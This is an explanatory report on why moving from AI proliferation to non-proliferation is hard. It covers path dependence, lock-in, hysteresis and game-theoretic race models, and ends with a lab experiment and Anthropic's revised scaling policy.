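# Attractor states and lock-in: what makes it hard to move from AI proliferation to non-proliferation

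## What proliferation, path dependence and lock-in mean

AI proliferation is the spread of advanced artificial intelligence to more companies, states and individuals, or growth in what its leading holders already have. A few developers, most of them in the United States and China, train the most capable models at any given time, called frontier models. Other developers tend to reach a similar level within months, and some publish their models for anyone to download. The US and Chinese governments both regard AI as a source of economic and military strength. Some researchers, officials and campaigners want non-proliferation, meaning policies to reverse the spread or to slow work at the frontier.

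How hard it would be to move from AI proliferation to non-proliferation depends a good deal on timing. A restriction that would have cost little five years ago may be very expensive today and impossible five years from now. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have all studied such processes, and writers on AI have borrowed their vocabulary, often loosely. This does damage because it blurs the difference between a change that is expensive to reverse and one that is irreversible. Who should pay is worth discussing only if reversal is possible; otherwise the money is better spent on something else.

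### What spreads, and in which direction

Advanced AI has several components that spread in different ways: model weights, know-how, compute and development projects. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are a computer file that anyone who has it can copy at almost no cost. A developer who publishes the weights, creating an open-weight model, cannot recall them. Know-how spreads more slowly, through papers, code and employees who change jobs, but states cannot seize it at a border. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and processing used to train and run models, is physical. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024), a Cambridge master's thesis, cites the standard case for regulating it: compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", and very few firms can make the chips. States can start or close down development projects, each of which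 has its own staff, funding, data centres and political supporters.

Kembery worried that a control that works on chips might do nothing about weights already on thousands of hard drives. He thought regulators had designed their rules for large, expensive, visible data centres, and that the rules would become less effective as capable models became smaller, easier to hide, easier to enhance after training, trainable on scattered hardware, and free to download. He uses "AI proliferation" only for this shift. This report uses the term more broadly, which requires a distinction from nuclear arms control.

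Horizontal proliferation is the spread of advanced AI to more holders, such as when a state sets up its first frontier project. Vertical proliferation is growth in what the leading holders have, such as when a company trains a successor to the world's best model.

A policy can stop vertical growth without stopping horizontal spread, or the reverse, though people often speak as if one policy would deal with both. Suppose that one developer leads and three others will reach its present level in a year. If a treaty only freezes the leader, vertical growth stops, but horizontal spread continues, and in a year all four developers hold that level. If an export ban instead cuts the three followers off from chips, the leader remains the only holder, but its systems keep improving. Someone who fears that terrorists will get help with a biological weapon has most reason to care about the number of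 holders. The capability of the most advanced systems matters more to someone who fears that developers will lose control of their own systems. Someone whose main fear is concentrated power may think that the export ban makes things worse.

The two directions are also connected, because algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that lower the compute needed for a given capability, comes partly from work at the frontier. Kembery suggested that if frontier models began to automate this research, their growth would quickly cut costs for everyone behind them, which he called a "slipstream effect". If he is right, a slowdown at the frontier would also slow horizontal spread somewhat, but not stop it.

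### Attractor states

An attractor state is a condition that a system tends to move towards, and to return to after a moderate disturbance. The usual picture is a ball in a hilly landscape. The philosopher Will MacAskill uses it in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The ball may roll up and down for a long time, but it ends in some valley. The valley floor is the attractor, the slopes represent whatever brings the system back after a disturbance, and the height of the lowest ridge represents the size of the push needed to move it out. If the landscape has several valleys, the ball's resting place depends on where it has been.

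To call a state an attractor, one has to show a restoring force, meaning a mechanism that undoes departures from that state, and a real disturbance after which the system came back. Until such a disturbance has tested it, the mechanism is only a theory. Persistence alone could be luck, as when a ball stays put on a flat table because nobody has pushed it.

In *Path Dependence*, the economic historian Douglas Puffert reports a case from farming that comes close to meeting this standard. Farmers can control pests with chemicals, or they can rely partly on predatory insects that eat the pests. But spray drifting from neighbouring fields often makes the predatory insects useless. This creates a restoring force, because a farmer who stops spraying while the neighbours continue has good reason to start again. The established method has still sometimes given way when a new pest invaded or the old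 pests became resistant. Chemical farming in such a district is therefore an attractor only with respect to some disturbances, such as one farmer's change of mind.

Any claim that something is stable has to specify what it is stable against. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, notes that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. One of its historical examples involves restraint. Japan, while it was quite isolated, almost completely suppressed the use of guns. When an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government began to re-equip with firearms. The restraint had been stable against events inside Japan, but not against the arrival of a well-armed foreign power.

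To show that rapid AI proliferation is an attractor, one needs evidence of a pause, rule or export ban that slowed the spread and of a mechanism that then reversed the slowdown. Years in which nobody seriously tried restraint are weak evidence either way. One should also look for forces that work against proliferation. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes two well-known scenarios of gradual AI catastrophe for including only feedback that makes the danger worse and leaving out the strikes, protests and political movements that past technologies have provoked. The same criticism applies to a description of the AI race in which every force leads to proliferation.

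### Path dependence

A process is path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the best-known model of path dependence. In the model, people choose in turn between two technologies, A and B, and each becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

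In the simple version that Puffert sets out, a person who likes A gets 10 from it when it has no other users, and would get 8 from B. A person who likes B has the opposite tastes. Every ten earlier adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everybody. Write a and b for the number of people who have already adopted A and B. A person who likes B will then desert to A as soon as

8 + a/10 > 10 + b/10, that is, as soon as a − b > 20.

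Until one technology has a large enough lead, people choose according to their own tastes, and the lead shifts depending on who happens to arrive. After that, every new arrival chooses the leader, so the lead keeps growing. The process has two stable outcomes, and chance in the order of early arrivals decides which one it reaches. If A wins, its own qualities don't explain why. The increasing returns that widened the gap also restore it after small losses. If A leads by 60 and a handful of people defect to B, the next arrival still does better with A.

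In Arthur's second example, everyone has the same tastes. Technology A is worth 10 at the start and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while technology B is worth 4 at the start and gains 3. Past thirty adoptions, a population that had chosen B would be better off. But nobody chooses B, because the first person to do so would get 4 instead of 10. After ninety adoptions, people get 19 from A, when they could have had 31 from B. Arthur concluded that an economy can end up with an inferior technology, that this outcome could not have been predicted from supply and demand, and that it may be hard to change with ordinary taxes and subsidies.

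The famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, comes from *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985). The layout grew out of attempts to stop the typebars of an early typewriter from jamming. At the start of the 1880s there were little more than 5,000 of these typewriters in the United States, and better designs that did not jam were arriving. Then typists learned to touch-type on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines adopted it too.

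David names three ingredients of lock-in. The first is technical interrelatedness, which means that the parts of a system have to fit together. A typewriter is worth more if trained typists can use it, and a typist's training is worth more if offices own the right machine. The second is economies of scale, which made the whole system cheaper to use as it spread. The third is sunk cost, or investment that people cannot easily undo. Makers could change a keyboard cheaply, but retraining typists was expensive, so makers adapted the machines to the typists. David adds that expectations may matter a great deal. A system can win because buyers expect it to. Theorists call this a coordination game, a situation with two or more stable outcomes in which each party's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

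In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), the political scientist Paul Pierson applied the argument to politics, which he thought was more prone to such processes than most of social life. The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) lists his four reasons. First, political action is mostly collective, so joining a cause is worthwhile only if others join. Second, institutions are dense, and each new one has to fit the old. Third, people who hold authority can use it to gain more. Fourth, politics is so complex and opaque that people often fail to see that a policy has gone wrong, or why. Pierson concluded that some courses of action become almost impossible to reverse once a government has begun them.

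Jedlička applies path dependence to AI. Citing Pierson, he attributes lock-in less to technical superiority than to coordination effects, sunk costs, organisational routines, governance arrangements and small accidents. He expects early choices, such as whether a leading developer publishes its model's weights or sells access to a closed model, to shape what later developers and regulators can do. This is plausible, but he argues by analogy with railways and software and does not measure the effect.

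### When is a path-dependent outcome a mistake?

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), the economists Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice persists but does no harm, as when a man parts his hair on the left at the age of ten and does so for life. In the second, people choose sensibly on what they know and later learn that another choice would have served them better. They may regret the choice, but they could not have known to make a different one. Only the third degree is a real failure, because a better arrangement was feasible and people could have known it was better, but they did not get it. Liebowitz and Margolis object that the literature moves from the modest claim that history matters, which is true almost everywhere, to the strong claim that it causes such failures. They doubt that anyone has found a convincing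 example of one.

Their reason is that avoidable losses attract people who can profit by avoiding them. In Arthur's second example, whoever owned B could sell it below cost to the early adopters and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis also disputed the evidence on keyboards. David had cited a US Navy experiment in which retraining typists on the rival Dvorak keyboard paid for itself within ten days. They showed that the experiments behind such claims were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that found an advantage of two to six per cent for Dvorak. Puffert reports another expert's estimate of about ten per cent, but he accepts their main claim, that switching would cost more than it was worth.

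That seriously weakens the popular story that the world is stuck with an absurd keyboard out of inertia, but much of the case for path dependence survives. Liebowitz and Margolis did not refute David's account of how QWERTY won, which rested on who taught touch typing and on which machines. Their remedy also requires foresight, and people choosing between new technologies seldom have much. Besides affecting efficiency, path dependence determines who wins and who loses, which their three grades leave out. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David answered that the policy implications of his view were subtler than his critics supposed.

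For AI, Liebowitz and Margolis's sorting of cases is more useful than their optimism. Someone who thinks the wide spread of AI is good can accept everything in Arthur's model and still deny that anything needs repair. Someone else may think that restraint would have been wise a decade ago, but that hardly anyone could have known it then and nothing can be done now. Advocates of a slowdown today make the most demanding claim, that a better arrangement is feasible and that we know enough to choose it. Liebowitz and Margolis would rightly ask them to name the arrangement and account for its drawbacks. But in their account, the way out usually depends on an owner who makes money by promoting the better product. Nobody owns a slowdown, so no firm can sell one at a loss now and recover the money later. Governments, or developers acting together, would have to organise it, and whether their rivalry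 would let them is a problem for game theory.

### Lock-in

Economists in the tradition of Arthur and David call a process locked in when it has reached a stable outcome that the people involved have no reason to leave. Writers on the long-term future use the term differently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that a feature of the world is locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and is much less uncertain afterwards, with far fewer outcomes having more than a trivial probability. They mean the uncertainty of an extremely well-informed observer who had watched millions of similar civilisations, so a person's private change of opinion does not count.

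This definition is about prediction, whereas the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier defined lock-in by difficulty, as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. Finnveden and his co-authors avoid that wording because it requires saying for whom change is impossible. If a ruler could change the law tomorrow but certainly will not, change is still possible. They admit that their own definition does not distinguish a society that rashly fixes its values from one that has thought for a long time and is unlikely to change its mind.

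MacAskill calls theirs the best definition he knows, but still finds the term awkward. "Lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, while many of the cases that concern him are like the ruler's, where change is possible but nobody makes it. Defining a locked-in state as one that will probably persist requires deciding what counts as the same state. A society might be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust, so that it is always changing. Or it might pass a moment that settles a great deal about later events while its institutions go on changing. His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after the arrival of superintelligence. There is also no sharp line at which uncertainty has fallen "significantly". He still thinks there is a large amount of predictable path dependence, and he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily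 not have happened, that last a very long time, and that predictably change how good the future is.

MacAskill is right that lock-in is a matter of degree. The word is too well established to give up, but it does no harm if it means a strong form of path dependence, after which a much smaller set of outcomes remains likely. A claim of lock-in also has to specify which feature is locked in and for how long. Both Forethought papers consider periods of millions of years, partly because they discuss institutions that AI itself would enforce. For AI proliferation, a decade or two is long enough. For example, while one company holds the weights of a dangerous model, the number of groups able to run it in 2035 could be one or ten thousand. Once the company publishes the weights, the low numbers are no longer likely, but the capability of the best model of 2035 is as uncertain as before.

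A lasting and effective ban would be a lock-in too. The word carries no verdict on whether the outcome is good.

### Three grades of reversibility

Lock-in describes how much the range of possible futures has narrowed, but not what it would take to widen it again. To describe that, it helps to distinguish three grades of reversibility: hard to reverse, hysteretic and irreversible.

A change is costly to reverse when someone who is willing to pay can undo it. Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is an example. Britain's Great Western Railway kept its own gauge for over half a century before giving it up in 1892. Spain's gauge still differs from France's, which has become more of a nuisance as Spain has integrated with the rest of Europe. The obstacle to conversion is the cost. Puffert gives an estimate of five billion dollars, which Spain has so far not thought worth paying.

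Hysteresis means that the conditions needed to leave a state differ from those that would have prevented entry into it. Every switching cost produces a little hysteresis, but the term is worth reserving for cases where removing the original cause does not remove the effect and no single party can pay enough to leave the state. Arthur's second example shows how this difference develops. At the start, 6 units of compensation would persuade a person to try B, but after ninety adoptions of A it takes 15.

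Britain's small coal wagons are an example of lock-in. Mines and other private owners held most of them under rules that had made sense in the mid-nineteenth century. By the early twentieth century, the railways had to haul even antiquated wagons at set rates or compensate the owners, and they would save little until a large share of the wagons had gone. One economic historian has defended the wagons as a convenient way to deliver coal in small lots. A later study found that few customers benefited from this, and that replacing the wagons and related equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent. The wagons stayed in use until the state had nationalised both the railways and the mines after the Second World War. A different ownership rule in 1850 might have avoided the problem. The case is also evidence against Liebowitz and Margolis, because much of the cost of switching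 came from property rules and fell when those rules changed.

A change is irreversible when no available action can restore the earlier state. The extinction of a species is a clear example, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman count human extinction as a lock-in. But human extinction might not end civilisation permanently. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would eventually build a civilisation. Claims about AI also need to specify what cannot be restored. A developer that has published a model's weights will never again be their only holder, but governments can still affect whether the people who downloaded them have enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

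## How rivalry keeps developers and states racing

A race can continue even when everyone in it would rather stop. Each developer compares slowing down alone with keeping up, and if keeping up looks better, nobody slows down. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. A joint slowdown might be better for everyone, but it would last only if it were also an equilibrium. It might not be, because a developer may gain even more by racing once the others have slowed down.

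### Why careful teams cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

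Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en),

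or s = 1 if the formula gives more than that. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each settles on a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Five such teams bring it to 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, they take full precautions.

If all the teams were more careful than at the equilibrium, each would gain more than it risked by cutting precautions, and they would drift back down. Armstrong and colleagues describe a ratchet, in which every team lowers its precautions a little in response to the others until they reach the equilibrium. A race therefore has the pull back toward equilibrium that an attractor state needs, though so far only in theory.

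"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because e measures the gap between winning and losing as a share of the gap between winning and disaster. A low e can therefore describe friendly teams, or bitter rivals who fear disaster much more than defeat. Much of the later debate is about how low e is.

In the model, knowing more about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks. If all teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead.

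### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

People who think a slowdown is hopeless usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong whose title rejects this view, summarizes their argument as the claim that if we don't build powerful AI, a rival will, and that would be worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. A promise to hold back is useless by itself, because a rival who believed the promise would race to take advantage of it.

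Dasdan (2025), in the working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes this view of AI. He lists five conditions for a coordination failure that resists the usual remedies, one of which is that racing is each party's best choice whatever the others do, and argues that AI development meets all five. His evidence is the drone war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But those countries were already at war, and neither had reason to fear that its own drones would destroy it. That fear might make states behave differently with AI.

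Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions made by advocates of racing. The first is that whichever state first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, gains a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. They argue that these assumptions also give states reasons not to race. A state that is about to lose has reason to attack the leader's data centres or steal its work. A system able to overpower every army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and they would probably have little time to prevent this, because only very fast progress could produce so large an advantage. Even if they kept control, the few people in command of the system could overthrow their own government. Winning is therefore worth much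 less than it seems, and a state that expected its rival to hold back would prefer to hold back too.

Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It has two Nash equilibria, mutual restraint and a mutual race, and both states prefer the first. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps these last two figures, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did and contradict their text.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This low threshold doesn't show that trust is easy, because the payoffs are illustrative and not estimates.

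Katzke and Futerman write as though any non-negligible risk of war, lost control or a coup would be enough to stop a state from building superintelligence once it trusted its rival not to, but the risk may have to be larger than that. In their own example, the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. If China would build only out of fear of the United States, growing trust lowers the 20 per cent and weakens the reason to build. But a government that also wants supremacy for its own sake might well accept the 10 per cent risk even if it were sure that its rival had stopped. Katzke and Futerman rule this out by assuming that states seek only security.

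Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) also treats the race as a trust dilemma, according to later papers that build on it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, showed that one model can produce either game. They work at RAND, an American research organisation, and their subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries each choose a baseline route to AGI or an accelerated one that neglects risk. The first to arrive gets A and the second gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates arrives first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore adds

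(0.5 − x)(A − B)

to a country's expected reward. If this is more than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual caution becomes stable, and both prefer it.

Which game best describes the race therefore depends on the size of a few quantities that nobody has measured. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, which is a bigger problem for advocates of restraint. If its rival accelerates, a country suffers the harm c whether or not it joins in, so it may as well accelerate too. In this model, greater fear of AGI can create a second stable outcome, but it cannot make mutual acceleration unstable.

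Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Either country can then punish cheating by accelerating permanently, and this threat can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. It works only if each country can detect cheating and if mutual caution brings better returns in the meantime than mutual acceleration. The threat also weakens as AGI comes to seem close, because AGI ends the game and leaves no later round for punishment. An agreement that would have held while AGI was remote can therefore fail later, even if neither country's aims have changed. Cooperation may also become easier over time. In another RAND study, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate on the way to AGI and concludes that they could create the conditions for cooperation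 on non-proliferation.

### Four possible worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a May 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to work out how high the danger must be. Two of the seven authors hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, but the paper sets out its mathematics in full, so readers can check it.

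In the model, two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each decide whether to race or to pause. The capability gap Δ is the Frontrunner's lead in such things as computing power and research, and it is 0 at parity. Technological uncertainty σ determines how much such a lead is worth. If both states make the same choice, the Frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the usual mathematical constant. With σ at 0.1, that is 50 per cent at parity, 73 per cent with a lead of 0.1 and 88 per cent with a lead of 0.2. A state that races while the other pauses gains as much as an extra lead of 0.15 would give it.

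A safe win is worth 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser shares fully in the benefits at W = 0 and gets nothing at W = 1. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states suffer a catastrophe C times as bad as a safe win is good.

Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that pauses takes full precautions, and that a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe. They base this figure on surveys of AI researchers. Median estimates of the risk of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of comparably bad outcomes. The choice of 15 per cent is a judgement, and a lower figure would make a mutual pause harder to sustain. At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, their formulas make a mutual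 pause stable once C reaches about 1.6. With a risk of 5 per cent, C would have to reach about 2.9.

A recent survey seems to support the higher figure. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts saw a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between developers or states would cause catastrophic harm by late 2030 if nobody took further precautions. But they could count financial losses above 100 billion dollars as catastrophic, which is far milder than what C stands for, so the two figures are not estimates of the same thing.

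Each state now compares pausing with racing, first supposing that its rival pauses and then supposing that it races. It will keep to a mutual pause if

C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1,

where q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. The likelier a state is to lose a careful contest, the more it gains by cutting corners, and the more it must fear the catastrophe before it will refrain. A similar formula, usually with a much higher threshold, gives the C above which a state would pause even while its rival raced.

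Four worlds result:

- In Preemption, a mutual race is the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma belongs here.
- In Trust, a mutual race and a mutual pause are both stable, so the states' expectations of each other decide which they get.
- In Subversion, the only stable outcome is lopsided. The Frontrunner pauses, and the Laggard races in the hope of overtaking it.
- In Safe Harmony, a mutual pause is the only stable outcome.

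The formulas give the following ranges of C for a winner-take-all race (W = 1) with low uncertainty (σ = 0.1).

| Frontrunner's lead | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | none | above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | none | above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | below 1.4 | none | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A pause is harder to start when one side has a modest lead than when the two are level, because the Laggard would probably lose a careful contest. A long lead allows the Frontrunner to be cautious, but a moderately frightened Laggard will exploit that caution. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the benefits, so that W is 0.7, a mutual pause at parity becomes stable at a C of about 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling the uncertainty has almost the same effect, because sprinting helps less when luck decides more of the result.

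The "moratorium" in this paper's model is a slow contest with no risk. If both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence. Under a real ban, nobody would get the benefits of superintelligence while the ban lasted, so a government impatient for them would find a ban less attractive than the moratorium in the model.

### A worked example of hysteresis

A simpler invented example shows how history can decide the outcome. Two equal states choose whether to pause or race. A safe win is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If both pause, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe costs each of them C. If only one races, it wins, but with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If both race, each is equally likely to win, and the risk is 25 per cent. A state's expected payoffs are then:

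| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State pauses | 0.5 | −0.15C |
| State races | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.375 − 0.25C |

The 0.375 is half of the 75 per cent chance that the race ends safely.

A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by racing alone, which requires 0.5 ≥ 0.85 − 0.15C, or C of at least about 2.33. A mutual race is stable if neither state would gain by pausing alone, which requires 0.375 − 0.25C ≥ −0.15C, or C of at most 3.75. So only the race is stable when C is below about 2.33, only the pause is stable when C is above 3.75, and both are stable in between.

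Suppose that both governments at first think little of the danger, with C at 1, and so they race. Some years later, frightening evidence convinces both that C is 3. Had they believed this from the beginning and expected each other to act on it, neither would have started, because a mutual pause yields 0.5 and racing alone yields only 0.40. But now that both are racing, each expects −0.375 if it continues and −0.45 if it stops alone, so both continue, even though a mutual pause would be much better for them. A C of 2.33 would have been enough to keep a pause in place, but fear alone will not end the race until C passes 3.75. This is an example of hysteresis, because the race continues after the low estimate of danger that started it has been abandoned.

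States can move from racing to pausing without any change in C. At C = 3, a state does better to pause if it thinks its rival is at least 43 per cent likely to pause too. That threshold rises to 83 per cent at C = 2.5 and falls to about 13 per cent at C = 3.5. An agreement that each side could check might give both states enough confidence to pause. When C is below 2.33, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement would also need penalties.

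A state might even get its rival to pause by stopping first, if it did so openly and could not secretly start again. The rival would then expect 0.5 from pausing and 0.40 from racing. But this depends on the rival sharing the state's estimate of the danger. A rival that put C at 2 would expect 0.55 from racing, and the state that had stopped would be left with −0.45.

### What the models leave out

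As that last case shows, states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from what other states perceive and from the actual danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of uncontrolled AI is rising. They cite a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI was a threat to humanity, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit that year. Much of this evidence is now about three years old, and none of it measures C, how a government values catastrophe against victory. Even if the public becomes more afraid of AI, officials' fear of a foreign rival can grow faster.

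The value of winning also depends on what governments believe AGI could do. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a country safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. If governments believed him, they would see less advantage in winning, and a pause would be easier to sustain. But Karl Mueller replies in the same volume that a government may act on its fear of a disarming strike even if such a strike is technically impossible.

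Sarah Kreps thinks a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, because she sees the greatest danger in a long period when states cannot tell what their rivals have. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem, because competition already leads companies to skimp on safety. Judging by the models, whether openness helps depends on what rivals learn about each other. Trust depends on knowing whether the other side has stopped, whereas the added danger in *Racing to the Precipice* comes from knowing how capable each side is. But an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model will probably also learn something about how advanced its owner is.

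The example assumed two players, which makes restraint easier to sustain. In an extended version of this invented example, a mutual pause divides the value of a safe win equally among all the states, while a lone racer still wins with a 15 per cent risk. A pause is then stable only if C is at least 3.44 with three states, or 5 with ten, because adding states shrinks each one's share of the pause but not the reward for racing alone. Armstrong and colleagues likewise found that more teams usually mean more danger, except in some races where capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. On the whole, horizontal proliferation makes a vertical slowdown harder to maintain.

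A state's leaders may also have different incentives from the country as a whole. A president who faces an election in two years may have good reason to race even if the country does not. Roussel and colleagues list such games within games among the things their model omits.

The binary choice between racing and pausing may be the most important assumption. Roussel and colleagues attribute the worlds of Trust and Subversion to two changes they made to the older model. They allow states only two levels of safety, and they let the harm from a catastrophe exceed the value of victory. The second change adds less than it appears to. Enmity in *Racing to the Precipice* is a ratio, so a C of 3 in a winner-take-all race is equivalent to an enmity of 0.25 there. In that model, teams can adjust their safety in small steps, and when they know nothing about capabilities, each set of conditions produces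 just one level of safety. Teams then become gradually more careful as the fear of disaster grows, regardless of history.

So the second stable outcome, and the hysteresis that comes with it, seems to depend on restraint being all or nothing. That is realistic for some decisions, since a government either joins a treaty or stays out. But companies can lengthen their tests or delay a release by degrees, and to that extent a race could ease gradually as fear grows, without a jump from one equilibrium to another. Roussel and colleagues expect such a middle option to be rational only under very specific conditions, but they have not modelled it.

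### An AI race in the laboratory

There is little direct evidence on whether people behave as these models predict. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also paid more immediately, earning 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose Unsafe. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. Whoever had gone further then won a prize of 100. Players who won or tied could lose all their earnings. This risk grew with their share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent,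 depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions: that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, and that a person's general taste for risk would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. People in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often, and scores on a separate test of risk preferences did not predict choices. The researchers found the result in their title afterwards, when they looked for other patterns.

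The clearest pattern was imitation. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002). The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). When the analysis left out first-round choices, the effect was smaller and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction. Players who were behind did tend to take more risks in this experiment, but "drives" in the paper's title is too strong, and the researchers themselves warn against a causal reading.

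The game also differs from the feared AI race because an Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, so the experiment cannot show whether fear of a shared catastrophe would hold states back. The 10 per cent group hardly faced a dilemma, since under the game's rules two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, against 59 for two who always chose Safe. And people who play online for a few minutes and for small sums, without advisers, laws or voters to answer to, are poor stand-ins for a cabinet or a company board. The study does suggest that people can copy a rival's risky behaviour without any special liking for risk. Players also copied caution, since a Safe move by the opponent made them more likely to switch to Safe.

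### Anthropic drops its unilateral pledge

A company that pauses AI development alone is betting that its rivals will do the same. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, once pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge was in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of its more capable models. Version 3.0 of the policy, a complete rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

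Anthropic is reasoning like a player who expects the others to race. If it stopped while close rivals continued, it would lose its position, and the world would still face the danger from their models. A company with a long lead can stop for a while and stay in front, like the Frontrunner that can be careful without losing its lead. If rivals will carry on regardless, Anthropic's new position is hard to fault, and in the invented example any state with a C below 3.75 would also race.

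Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, so the newsletter Transformer's headline, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was too sweeping as a forecast. But there is a strong objection to Anthropic's change. Competitors are most tempted to cut corners when they are close together, which is when a pledge that applies only to a clear leader lapses. Every developer can also adopt the same rule. If three companies are level and each will pause only with a significant lead, none of them pauses, even if all three think the danger is grave. By announcing the rule, Anthropic also gave its rivals reason to think it was less likely to stop, and in a trust dilemma that belief can decide what they do.

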